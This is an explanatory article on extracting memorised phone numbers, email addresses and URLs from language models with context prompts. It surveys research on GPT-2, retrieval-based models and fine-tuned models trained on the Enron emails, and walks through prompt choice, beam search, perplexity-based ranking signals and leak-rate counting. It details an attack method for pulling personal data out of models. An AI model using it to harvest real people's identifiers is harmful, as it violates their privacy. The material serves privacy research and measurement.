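# Extracting phone numbers, email addresses and URLs from language models with context prompts

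## Why language models can repeat personal identifiers

A large language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents. It can sometimes reproduce parts of those documents word for word, including phone numbers, email addresses and URLs. A string that points to one person or account is a personal identifier, which research papers usually classify as personally identifiable information (PII). Anyone who can send text to a model can try to extract these identifiers. One way is to use a context prompt, which consists of words that tend to come just before an identifier, such as "I can be reached at", and collect whatever the model writes next. Many of the resulting strings match nothing in the training data, but some are real, and the research is largely about how many are real and of which types.

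### How a model produces a phone number

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to give the training documents as high a probability as possible. To generate text, software picks one next token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, often from only the 40 or so most likely tokens, so a hundred runs on one prompt can give a hundred different continuations.

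Suppose an invented bookseller, Marta Quill, signs her emails "Marta Quill, Harbour Lane Books, tel. 202-555-0147", and this line appears two hundred times in the training data. Assume for simplicity that each digit is one token. A model that has learned only the general format of American phone numbers would give each of the ten digits about the same probability, so after "tel. 202-555-" it would produce the correct last four digits about once in 10,000 samples. If training on the repeated line has raised the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the chance of producing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and greedy decoding produces the number every time.

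This ability to reproduce a specific string because it was in the training data is called memorisation. Marta Quill's number exists in the model only as a higher probability of generating its digits, not as an entry the model can look up. That increase may appear with one prompt wording but not another.

### How identifiers get into the text

Much of the data used to train language models is ordinary web text, which includes the contact details people put on staff pages, in forum posts and in the notes to their software. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimated how many of these details appear in The Pile, an open training corpus from 2020. They ran pattern detectors over the whole corpus, checked 1,750 of the hits by hand, and scaled the totals down by the share that were genuine. They arrived at about 12.6 million instances of email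 addresses and roughly 300,000 of US and Canadian phone numbers. The phone figure is less reliable because most ten-digit strings that look like phone numbers are something else; one false match was a programming constant that begins with a Dallas area code.

An address in an email signature goes out with every message its owner sends, and each reply that quotes the message copies it again, as *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) points out. Models are more likely to leak identifiers that are repeated in their training data. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) found that models fine-tuned on three sets of documents produced an identifier about twice as often when it occurred twice as often in the data.

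Some models can also repeat identifiers that were not in their training data. A retrieval-based model searches a collection of text, called a datastore, while generating, and identifiers in the datastore can appear in its output. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, with the example of a company whose public service draws on its private documents.

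### Memorised, inferred or invented

A model can reveal something about a person without having memorised it. If Marta Quill writes in a chat about the ferry she takes to work and the price of a flat near the harbour, a model may work out which city she lives in. Makhlouf and colleagues call this inference and treat it as a separate attack, because the information comes from clues in the prompt. Inference can reveal a city, an age or an occupation, but not the last four digits of a phone number, because they can't be worked out from other facts about the owner.

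Language models also invent identifiers, which makes leaks harder to measure. A model given the words "please send an email to" will nearly always continue with something that looks like an email address, whether or not the address exists. Counting these strings is therefore a poor measure of memorisation, and researchers have to check them against the training data.

A model can generate a real email address without having memorised it. Company addresses often follow a pattern such as first name, dot, last name, so a model can arrive at a real one by combining a common name with a familiar domain. Makhlouf and colleagues count such a string as a leak because it exposes a real person's contact detail whether or not it was memorised. That seems right for measuring harm, but it overestimates memorisation, more so for email addresses than for phone numbers.

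*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, gives a formal definition of memorisation. A string is extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. If the string also occurs in at most *k* training documents, the model has "*k*-eidetic" memorisation of it. Counting documents helps distinguish worrying memorisation from harmless knowledge. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, can complete a San Francisco street address with a correct postcode, but that postcode may well occur in many documents, while a private person's phone number might occur in only one.

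### Where the attack came from

The idea of giving a model a lead-in and letting it complete the secret goes back to *The Secret Sharer* by Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018; published at USENIX Security in 2019). They added a single sentence containing a made-up US social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number.

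They called such a planted string a canary and devised a score, exposure, for how far a model gives it away. The tester lists every value the canary could have had, orders the list by the probability the model assigns, and finds the rank of the true value:

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank)

A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the true one ranks first, its exposure is about 30, the maximum; if it sits in the middle of the list, its exposure is 1. In their tests with a canary of this size, extraction always worked above 33 and never below 31. (The scores can pass the theoretical maximum because the team estimated them from a fitted curve.)

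Because real data might behave differently from planted secrets, the team also trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent card or social security numbers, and extracted three of the ten secrets they tested. Those models were tiny by later standards, and each trained on only a few megabytes of one person's mail. The team also planted canaries in the much larger training data of Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, which learned from billions of word sequences. Their extraction method could not recover even a canary they had inserted 10,000 times.

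The 2021 paper no longer used planted text. Its aim, as AIhub's *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number* (2021) explains, was to find text that had entered the training data naturally, without knowing in advance what to look for. The team chose GPT-2 for ethical reasons. According to Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, they picked a public model with public training data because an attack does the most harm when the model is public but its data is not.

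They generated 200,000 samples in each of three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with extra randomness at the start, and from five to ten tokens of web text. They ranked each set six times, each time by a different score meant to pick out memorised text. Most of the scores were based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model rates a text. They took 100 samples from the top of each ranking, 1,800 in all, searched for them on the web by hand, and had OpenAI check them against the training data.

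Of the 1,800 samples, 604 were memorised. Thirty-two of those contained contact details such as a phone number, postal address, email address or social media handle. Half of the 32 had details for businesses and half for private individuals. Another category, which can overlap with the first, contained 50 working URLs. One sample included a person's full name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers.

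Sixteen private people in 1,800 hand-picked outputs is not many, but the figure is easy to misread in both directions. The team was looking for any memorised text, including news stories and software licences as well as phone numbers, and it inspected only those 1,800 of 600,000 samples. But nobody knew how many phone numbers GPT-2's training data contained, so the count can't be turned into a leak rate, the share of the available identifiers that the model revealed.

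Two smaller experiments in the paper relate more directly to context prompts. In one, the team found a web page that listed many links to the discussion site Reddit, some of them dozens of times. They prompted GPT-2 with the text that came before these links and sampled 10,000 continuations. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), produced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times. The smallest, with 117 million, produced none of the tested links.

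The other experiment used the digits of π. Greedy decoding continued correctly for 25 digits after the prompt "3.14159" and for 799 digits after "pi is 3.14159". Context also mattered for the memorised samples. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had found 273 of these by prompting with snippets of web text. Using the same snippet again did not reliably reproduce any of them, but supplying everything that preceded the passage in the original reproduced nearly all. A prompt that fails to extract an identifier is therefore only weak evidence that the identifier is safe.

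Later work studied commercial systems. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting over 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries.

### What the attacker can see

Results depend heavily on how much access the experimenters give the attacker. At a minimum, the attacker can send a prompt and read the completion, as any chatbot user can. Makhlouf and colleagues give their attacker only this access. The attacker knows what a phone number looks like but not what probability the model assigned to the one it generated.

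Studies more often assume that the attacker also gets probabilities. In both Carlini papers, the attacker can obtain the probability of any text, and in the paper by Lukas and colleagues, the service returns the full list of probabilities for the next token. Huang and colleagues assume a service that completes text and also reports the perplexity of any text the user submits. An attacker with probabilities can sort a thousand strings that look like phone numbers and put the suspiciously likely ones first.

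An attacker who has the weights can run the model privately, as often as the hardware allows, and examine its internal state. Security researchers call this white-box access and the two weaker kinds black-box access. Anyone can download GPT-2's weights, but the studies above mostly don't use them in the attack, so that the findings are relevant to models behind a paid service.

Knowing the training data is separate from having access to the model. Someone who has half of a leaked email can prompt with the true prefix, the exact words that preceded the identifier, while someone without the email has to guess those words.

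### What the attacker wants

The 2021 attack on GPT-2 aimed to extract whole passages of training text. Any output that matched text in a training document counted as a success, whether it was a poem or a phone number.

An attacker, such as a spammer, may instead want any identifiers of a given type, no matter whose they are. To test for this, Huang and colleagues collected phrases that commonly precede phone numbers, email addresses and URLs, used them as prompts, and counted how many distinct identifiers in the output also occurred in the private data.

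An attacker who wants a named person's phone number fails if the model produces a real number that belongs to somebody else. Lukas and colleagues use "extraction" for recovering any identifier from the training data and "reconstruction" for putting the right identifier back into a given sentence. Reconstruction is harder and usually does more damage when it succeeds.

Papers on extraction use the word "targeted" differently. Huang and colleagues call an attack "targeted" when it seeks any phone number at all, while Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reserve the word for attacks on specific pieces of data or specific users. Two papers on "targeted extraction" may therefore have measured quite different things.

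### The Enron emails and The Pile

To tell a real identifier from an invented one, researchers need the model's training text. That text must contain real people's details that researchers may lawfully and ethically study, and very little text meets these requirements.

Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission made its employees' emails public during the investigation that followed. According to the Library of Congress's record, *Enron email dataset* (2015), the usual version holds about half a million messages from about 150 people, mostly senior managers. EDRP's *Enron Email Datasets* lists versions ranging from about 200,000 messages to more than a million.

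The Enron email archive contains a lot of repetition. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, started with 619,446 messages and kept 200,399 after removing folders that were mostly computer-generated, many of which held large numbers of duplicates. Of the remaining messages, 62% belonged to a conversation of two or more messages. The people who cleaned the commonly used version also replaced invalid addresses with made-up ones in the company's format, so a count of employee addresses can include some that never belonged to an employee.

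Researchers use these emails in two ways. Huang et al. and Lukas et al. treat them as a stand-in for a company's private archive and train a model on them, and Huang et al. also load them into a datastore. The other way is to test a model whose original training data included the emails, such as one trained on The Pile.

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a corpus of 825 gibibytes (GiB) that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources and made public. The sources include web pages, medical papers, computer code and court opinions. The group added the Enron emails, which take up 0.88 GiB, because its other sources contained hardly any email. It gave them double weight, so they appear twice in each full pass through the corpus, but they still make up only 0.14% of the text. The corpus is too large for anyone to search every document for personal information,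 as *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) acknowledges.

Several families of open models were trained on The Pile, including GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia. Pythia is especially useful for studying how leakage changes with model size because it comes in many sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Most developers of newer models don't disclose their training data. The developers of OLMo, another open family, do, but the makers of its training corpus had already filtered it for personal information, as Subramani and colleagues note.

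Makhlouf and colleagues call the Enron emails the only public corpus that is both rich in real identifiers and part of a known training set. Much of the quantitative evidence on this attack therefore comes from the email of one American company from around 2001, which contains North American phone numbers and uniform staff addresses. A corpus with different conventions could well leak identifiers at different rates.

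## The attack step by step

Huang and colleagues formulated a simple version of the attack, and other studies are easiest to understand by how they differ from it. Their version has five steps.

1. Collect phrases that often come just before a phone number, an email address or a URL.
2. Use the phrases as prompts and generate 10,000 candidates, each of which may or may not contain a real identifier.
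3. Score every candidate for signs that it was in the private data, and sort the candidates by score.
4. Keep the top 1,000.
5. Pull out the distinct identifiers and count how many occur in the private data.

The final count requires the set of all identifiers in the private data, which only the researchers have. A real attacker ends up with a list of phone numbers and must either trust the scores or call the numbers to check them.

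### Prompts and candidates

The context prompts are everyday phrases, like "I can be reached at" for phone numbers, "For more information, send email to" for email addresses and "Please visit our web site at" for URLs. The attacker can write them without knowing anything about the people in the archive. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) lists other starting points, including an empty prompt, text from the same field as the training data, and words known to occur in that data. A context prompt falls somewhere between the last two. "Please call us at" very probably occurs in a company's email, but the attacker doesn't know where, or whose number follows it.

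A well-chosen prompt reduces the number of samples an attacker must generate. After "I can be reached at", a model gives digits a high probability, while after an empty prompt it might write something unrelated, such as a recipe. In a separate attack, Huang and colleagues tried to recover whole emails, which have no typical lead-in. They prompted the model with random snippets of web text and generated 100,000 candidates, ten times as many as for identifiers.

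They generated the candidates by beam search, which tracks several partial texts in parallel. At each step the software extends every partial text with possible next tokens, computes the probability of each result, and keeps the most probable few. This can find a number that greedy decoding misses. Suppose the most likely word after "I can be reached at" is "my", and the first digit of a memorised number is only slightly less likely. Beam search keeps both openings, while greedy decoding continues only from "my". The text with the number soon becomes the more probable one, because each digit after the first is nearly certain. But the surviving texts tend to resemble one another, so 10,000 candidates may contain far fewer than 10,000 different numbers. Makhlouf and colleagues sampled at random instead, sending 5,000 prompts per run and taking one continuation of up to 256 tokens from each.

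Huang and colleagues used an odd "repetition penalty" of 0.75. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes the usual convention, in which a value above 1 makes a token less likely to appear again. Under that convention, 0.75 encourages repeats. A value above 1 would suit phone numbers badly because it would make every digit that had already appeared less likely, but a value below 1 also distorts the output by making those digits more likely.

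Whatever the settings, this step limits the result, because ranking cannot recover a number that the model never generated. Al Sahili and colleagues gave a model the true prefix of each passage and varied how many continuations it generated. The correct continuation ranked first more often as the number of continuations grew, but the gains shrank beyond about 20. An attacker with only a context prompt should need many more, because thousands of different numbers could reasonably follow "Please call us at".

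### Why low perplexity is not enough

The simplest membership signal, meaning a score that is supposed to show whether a text was in the model's data, is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens it is

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) × [log Pr(x₁) + log Pr(x₂ | x₁) + … + log Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

This averages the log-probabilities, changes the sign and exponentiates the result. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. The minimum perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token a probability of 1.

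Training raises the probability of the training text, so low perplexity is some evidence that a sample was in the training data. The evidence is weak because plenty of other text is also easy to predict. When Carlini and colleagues sorted 200,000 samples from GPT-2 by perplexity, those with the lowest perplexity included the full text of a standard software licence and several hundred copies of one website's user guidelines. GPT-2 had memorised these, but only because they occur so often. Other low-perplexity samples repeated one phrase over and over and weren't memorised.

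Company email has its own boilerplate, such as "Please let me know if you have any questions" and the confidentiality notice at the bottom. A phone number's perplexity stays high unless the model has memorised the digits well, so a half-memorised number still ranks below a polite closing line. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports that even when every candidate continues the same passage, the genuine continuation often doesn't have the lowest perplexity.

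### Correcting with a reference model

The remedy is to score the same text with a second model, the reference model, which never saw the private data:

calibrated perplexity(x) = perplexity of x under the target model ÷ perplexity of x under the reference model

Both models predict boilerplate easily, so its ratio is close to 1. A private phone number that the target model has memorised gets a low perplexity from the target and a high one from the reference, so its ratio is well below 1. The attacker sorts by ratio, lowest first.

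A calibrated perplexity of 0.25 means that the target model gave each token, on geometric average, four times the probability that the reference model did.

Carlini and colleagues instead divided the logarithms of the two perplexities, which can change the ranking. A drop in perplexity from 100 to 50 and a drop from 4 to 2 both give a plain ratio of 0.5, but the ratios of the logarithms are 0.85 and 0.50, so the log version favours text that the target model predicts well. They also used different reference models, smaller versions of GPT-2 trained on the same data, reasoning that a smaller model has less room to memorise rare text.

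The correction can make the attacker overlook a memorised number. If the reference model has memorised it too, perhaps because it is a company's published helpline, the ratio goes back towards 1. That may not matter much if the aim is to find private numbers. A bigger problem is that a model trained on a company's emails gives higher probability to anything written in their style, so an invented number in a typical office sentence can get a ratio below 1 without any memorisation.

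Length also matters, because perplexity is an average over the whole candidate. Suppose each of a phone number's ten digits has a probability of 0.9 under the target model and 0.1 under the reference. On its own, the number has a calibrated perplexity of 0.11. If the candidate includes another 40 tokens that both models predict equally well, its calibrated perplexity rises to 0.64, and the number may drop out of the top of the list. Carlini and colleagues tried to limit this dilution by taking the lowest perplexity over any 50 consecutive tokens, but that window is still several times the length of a phone number.

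### Five candidates ranked twice

Suppose someone has trained a model on the emails of Harbour Lane Books, the invented shop where Marta Quill works. The emails contain four phone numbers: 202-555-0147 (Marta's), 202-555-0163, 202-555-0171 and 202-555-0198. An attacker prompts the model with "I can be reached at", generates five candidates and keeps three. The perplexities below are invented too.

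| Candidate | Target model | Reference model | Calibrated | Rank by perplexity | Rank by calibrated perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the number below. Thank you. | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 1 | 4 |
| 202-555-0100 or 202-555-0100 or 202-555-0100 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.96 | 2 | 5 |
| 202-555-0147 until six. | 4.0 | 16.0 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 202-555-0192 after lunch. | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 4 | 3 |
| 202-555-0163 most mornings. | 6.0 | 15.0 | 0.40 | 5 | 2 |

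Ranking by perplexity alone puts a stock sentence first and a repeated string second. Calibrating against a reference model moves both to the bottom, because the reference model predicts them almost as well as the target model does.

To find the identifiers in the candidates that remain, researchers use a pattern such as three digits, a separator, three digits, a separator and four digits. They run the same kind of pattern over the private data to build the answer key. If P is the set of identifiers in the private data and C is the set in the kept candidates, then

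verified count = |P ∩ C|

leak rate = |P ∩ C| ÷ |P|

where the bars mean the number of members and ∩ means the members that both sets share. With plain perplexity, the three kept candidates contain two distinct numbers, 202-555-0100 and 202-555-0147. Only Marta's is in the key, so the verified count is 1 and the leak rate is 25%. With calibrated perplexity, C contains the numbers ending in 0147, 0163 and 0192. The first two are in the key, which gives a verified count of 2 and a leak rate of 50%.

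The number ending in 0192 is a false positive that the model invented. It still got a calibrated perplexity of 0.50 because people at the shop write things like "after lunch". The attacker can't tell it from the other two.

### Other signals, and the access they need

A reference model isn't the only way to discount predictable text. Carlini and colleagues also used zlib, a common compression program that shrinks text by replacing repeated passages with short pointers. They divided the logarithm of the perplexity by the compressed size in bits:

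zlib score(x) = log perplexity(x) ÷ compressed size of x

A low score is suspicious because it means the text was easy for the model to predict but hard for zlib to compress. A phrase repeated a hundred times compresses to almost nothing, which raises its score and moves the sample down the list.

Huang and colleagues chose calibrated perplexity, saying that the GPT-2 study had found it the most effective signal. In that study's own counts, however, zlib found more memorised samples. Of 100 samples from near the top of each ranking, zlib found 59, 46 and 67 memorised ones, depending on how the text had been generated, while the better of the two reference models found 41, 42 and 58. But zlib mostly found common text such as news headlines and licences. It found only one of the random-looking strings that the GPT-2 team called high-entropy, against 13 and 10 for the two reference models. A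 phone number is closer to a random string than to a headline, so calibrated perplexity may still have been the right choice. Zlib can also hardly shrink a string of twelve characters, so all phone numbers compress to about the same size, and zlib would rank bare numbers much as plain perplexity does.

Min-K% ignores the easy parts of a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it on the hypothesis that unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable words. The attacker takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

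Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × (sum of log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the k% least probable tokens)

where E is the number of tokens in that group. A score closer to zero suggests membership.

This score could distinguish two phone numbers with the same perplexity. Suppose a model gives every digit of the first number a probability of 0.5. In the second, it gives eight digits a probability of 0.75 and the other two a probability of 0.1, which is no better than chance. Both numbers have a perplexity of 2.0, but with k set to 20, the first scores −0.69 and the second −2.30. The second number's lower score reflects its two guessed digits, and a phone number with even one wrong digit is useless to the attacker.

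A later variant, Min-K%++, first adjusts for how uncertain the model was at each position. In the form that *Gap-K%* (2026) gives, each token's value is

zₜ = (log Pr(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) ÷ σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the tokens the model could have produced there. The score is again the average over the lowest k%. A token then scores well if it was much likelier than its alternatives, even if the model was unsure overall.

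The remaining signal compares the candidate with slightly altered copies, called neighbours. The simplest score is the logarithm of the candidate's perplexity minus the neighbours' average log perplexity, and a strongly negative result suggests memorisation. Neighbours usually differ from the candidate in wording. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a version that changes only the personal details. For Marta Quill, an attacker could score "I can be reached at 202-555-0147" against fifty copies with other final digits. This is a small-scale version of exposure, the measure from *The Secret Sharer*. Because the rest of the sentence is the same in every copy, its style can't cause a false alarm of the "after lunch" kind.

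The signals need different kinds of access to the target model:

| Signal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | The perplexity of any chosen text |
| Calibrated perplexity | The same, plus a reference model to run |
| zlib | The same as perplexity, plus free compression software |
| Min-K% | The probability of each token in the candidate |
| Min-K%++ | The probability of every possible token at each position |
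| Altered neighbours | The perplexity of the candidate and of many altered copies |

None of these works for an attacker who sees only text. Makhlouf and colleagues assume such an attacker, so they skip the ranking and check every identifier in all 5,000 outputs. The attacker could still notice which numbers repeat, because a number to which the model assigns a high probability will appear in many samples.

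It is also unclear how much the elaborate signals improve the ranking. Al Sahili and colleagues used eleven of them to rank continuations of the same true prefix, and the best barely improved on plain likelihood. But their test could show little of the reference model's main advantage, because it only compared candidates for completing the same passage, whereas Huang and colleagues ranked phone numbers and boilerplate from many prompts in a single list.

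### How the counting rules change the result

Ranking affects the count only because of the cutoff. In the bookshop example, keeping all five candidates gives two hits whichever score the attacker uses. Keeping only the top two by calibrated perplexity also gives two hits, without the false alarm. A looser cutoff never lowers the verified count, but it usually gives the attacker more false numbers to sort through. A researcher measuring how much a model can leak should therefore look far down the list, while an attacker who intends to use the numbers would stop sooner.

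Al Sahili and colleagues measured this trade-off on 1,000 passages from The Pile. They took the top continuation for each passage and tested how well a cutoff on its likelihood separated right continuations from wrong ones. A strict cutoff that let through 5% of the wrong continuations kept about 37% of the right ones. Keeping 95% of the right ones meant letting through about half of the wrong ones.

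The cutoff in the standard attack is not entirely certain. Huang and colleagues give 1,000 for all their identifier counts in the first version of their paper. The main text of the published version repeats 1,000, but one caption gives 5,000 for almost entirely the same counts. The 5,000 is probably a mistake.

A memorised number can turn up in hundreds of candidates, and unless the attacker removes the duplicates before the cutoff, they take places that other numbers could have had. Carlini and colleagues dropped a sample when at least half of its three-word sequences also occurred in another sample. This works for long passages, but it can discard distinct phone numbers that appear in similar sentences. "I can be reached at 202-555-0147" and "I can be reached at 202-555-0163" share five of their six sequences, so the rule would discard one of two real numbers.

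Duplicates also matter in the final count, where a number that appears in 300 candidates should count once. The formula ensures this because P and C are sets, but only if the software recognises different spellings of the same identifier. Makhlouf and colleagues compare phone numbers by their ten digits and ignore capitalisation in email addresses. Otherwise "(202) 555-0147" and "202.555.0147" would count as two numbers, or fail to match the key.

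Whoever scores the output must also decide whether a near miss counts. Some tolerance makes sense for whole passages, since a copied email with one changed word is still a copied email. Huang and colleagues accept a passage when a standard measure of overlap, based on the longest sequence of words shared with the original, exceeds 0.5. They rightly require an exact match for identifiers. The false alarm in the example, 202-555-0192, differs by one digit from 202-555-0198, which is in the key. Accepting nine digits out of ten would raise the verified count from 2 to 3, even though the attacker would reach the wrong person. Any two numbers with the same area code and exchange already share six of their ten digits.

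Researchers who do accept near misses need to know how often they happen by chance. To check this, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of the Pythia models, along with 2,000 emails from another collection as a control. The team first removed emails that contained news articles, since the models could have seen those articles on the web.

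Generation software often returns the prompt and the continuation as one string, so it also matters which part the researchers search. Searching the whole string does no harm with a prompt like "I can be reached at", which contains no identifier. A true prefix is riskier because it may contain one. If the attacker's prompt is "Marta Quill, tel. 202-555-0147, fax", a search of the whole string finds Marta's phone number and counts it as the model's output, although the attacker typed it.

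For this reason, Makhlouf and colleagues search only the continuation. Their software searched the whole output when the text didn't begin with the prompt, which happened in 1.0% and 1.4% of outputs in two runs that they repeated with true prefixes. They warn that those counts may be slightly high. Searching only the continuation doesn't remove the problem completely, because a fax number often differs from the phone number beside it by a single digit. Luo and colleagues use the term "cue overlap" for the share of an identifier that someone could already read off the prompt.

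Finally, the number of outputs counted as memorised depends on what they are checked against. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports two checks of the same set of outputs. The researchers searched the internet by hand and judged more than 30% to be memorised. Exact matching against their own large collection of web text confirmed only 15%, because the collection lacked some of the text that the model had trained on.

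Two keys built from the Enron emails differ far more than that. Huang and colleagues kept only the body of each email and found 1,621 distinct phone numbers, 1,396 URLs and 758 email addresses. Makhlouf and colleagues' key has 27,262 phone numbers and 86,689 email addresses. Removing the headers takes out the senders' and recipients' addresses, which could explain much of the gap for email. But headers rarely contain phone numbers, so removing them can't explain why one key has about seventeen times as many as the other. A stricter search pattern or a smaller portion of the archive might explain that difference. If the smaller key leaves out numbers the model trained on, some of the strings that look invented in that study are real.

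## Experiments on private archives with a known answer key

To find out whether private text causes a leak, researchers can run the same attack on a model with and without access to that text. They can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a private archive, which changes its weights, or put the archive in a datastore, which leaves the weights unchanged. Huang and colleagues tried each method separately and then both together.

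### A model that looks up the next word

Their system is a nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. Its datastore has an entry for every position in the archive. Each entry pairs a vector, which is a list of numbers representing the text up to that point, with the token that came next. Before the model generates a token, the software turns the text so far into a vector of the same kind and finds the *k* entries whose vectors are closest to it. Closer entries count for more:

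p_kNN(y | x) ∝ sum of exp(−distance ÷ t) over the neighbours whose next token is y

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, and t is a constant, which was 1 in this study. An entry at distance 1 therefore gets about seven times the weight of an entry at distance 3. The software then mixes this lookup with the language model's own prediction:

p(y | x) = λ × p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y | x)

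The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the system is an ordinary language model.

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that Marta Quill's number was not in the public model's training data, so the model gives each of the last four digits a probability of 0.1. The shop's emails are in the datastore, and the lookup gives each correct digit 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the mixture gives each digit 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, which raises the chance of getting all four right from 0.01% to 1.3%. Raising λ to 0.5 increases it to about 6%. If fine-tuning has also raised the model's own probability to 0.5 per digit, the chance at λ = 0.3 is about 15%, compared with 6% for the fine-tuned model alone. The datastore and fine-tuning reinforce each other because every digit must be correct.

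### Zero, 28, 35 and 54 identifiers

Huang and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 as the public model and fine-tuned a copy on the Enron emails. They then ran their five-step attack on four set-ups. The perplexity column shows how well each set-up predicted emails outside its training data, and lower figures are better.

| Set-up | Perplexity | Phones | Emails | URLs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
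| Public GPT-2 | 30.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 20.63 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 28 |
| Public GPT-2 with private datastore | 18.41 | 11 | 16 | 8 | 35 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 with private datastore | 16.12 | 25 | 23 | 6 | 54 |

Public GPT-2, in the first row, got the same kind of prompts and produced none of the identifiers in the key, so nearly all of what the other three leaked must have come from the emails. Consistent with this, the count of 54 fell to 0 when the team removed the identifiers from both the datastore and the fine-tuning text.

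Even the worst set-up leaked only 1.4% of the 3,775 identifiers in the answer key. Each figure is a single count with no error bar. If the counts varied like tallies of independent events, the gap between 28 and 35 could easily be chance, while the gap between 28 and 54 would be nearly three standard deviations. But identifiers aren't independent, since one prompt can bring out several, so this calculation overstates the significance of the gaps. The fall in URLs from 8 to 6 when the team added fine-tuning to the datastore is probably noise too. Huang and colleagues gave the same counts in their May 2023 preprint and in the version published later that year at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. This makes a typing error unlikely, but it doesn't show that a second run would produce the same counts.

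The paper concludes that a private datastore is a bigger privacy problem than private fine-tuning, but the evidence is weak. It rests on 35 identifiers extracted with the datastore against 28 with fine-tuning. The paper's other attack, which tries to recover whole passages, gives the opposite order. On the Enron archive, it produced 591 good reconstructions with the datastore and 620 with fine-tuning. On a second archive, of medical transcriptions, it produced 122 with the datastore and 769 with fine-tuning. In every comparison, adding a private datastore to an already fine-tuned model made it leak more. Identifiers rose from 28 to 54, Enron passages from 620 to 656, and medical passages from 769 to 812.

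The team also varied the two settings of the lookup, using the fine-tuned model with the private datastore. Raising either one improved the predictions, but a larger λ increased the leak, as expected from the arithmetic above, while a larger *k* reduced it. With few neighbours, the closest entries may all come from one person's emails. With a thousand, other people's emails contribute different digits and make the right ones less likely. A company could therefore reduce the leak by consulting more neighbours without losing accuracy, at least over the range in this experiment, whereas lowering λ would make its system less useful. For the main results, the team had chosen the values that best predicted a held-out set of emails, trying λ from 0.1 to 0.5 and *k* from 64 to 2,048, to simulate a company that tunes for usefulness and doesn't check for leaks.

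### Three attacks on fine-tuned GPT-2

Lukas and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, but with more kinds of text and several sizes of GPT-2. They defined three attacks as games that differ in what the attacker knows at the start.

In extraction, the attacker can query the model and knows how many distinct identifiers the training data contains, but has none of its text. The attacker submits a list of at most that many identifiers. The score is the expected leak rate.

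In reconstruction, the attacker has a training sentence with the personal details blanked out, such as "[MASK] signed the lease on Harbour Lane", and must fill in one particular blank. The score is the probability that the attacker fills it in correctly.

Inference is the same game with a list of possible answers that includes the correct one. The term has a narrower meaning here than in Makhlouf and colleagues' paper.

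The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, on the Enron emails, and on Yelp reviews of dentists, psychologists and other healthcare providers. The "health" text therefore consists of customer reviews, not medical records. Software tagged 21 classes of personal detail in each dataset.

For extraction, they sent 15,000 empty prompts, with no context, and collected about 4 million tokens of output. Some details in the output could have come from GPT-2's original training, so they also sampled 13 million tokens from the public model and removed any details that also appeared there. This control is stricter than a zero in a table because it removes famous names and other chance matches one at a time. It can also remove real leaks, for instance when a private person shares a name with an actor.

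These are the results for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, without any privacy protection:

| Training text | Extraction: share of key recovered | Extraction: share of output that was real | Reconstruction | Inference from 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 29.6% | 18.3% | 70.1% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 35.4% | 12.7% | 50.5% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 14.3% | 1.7% | 28.3% |

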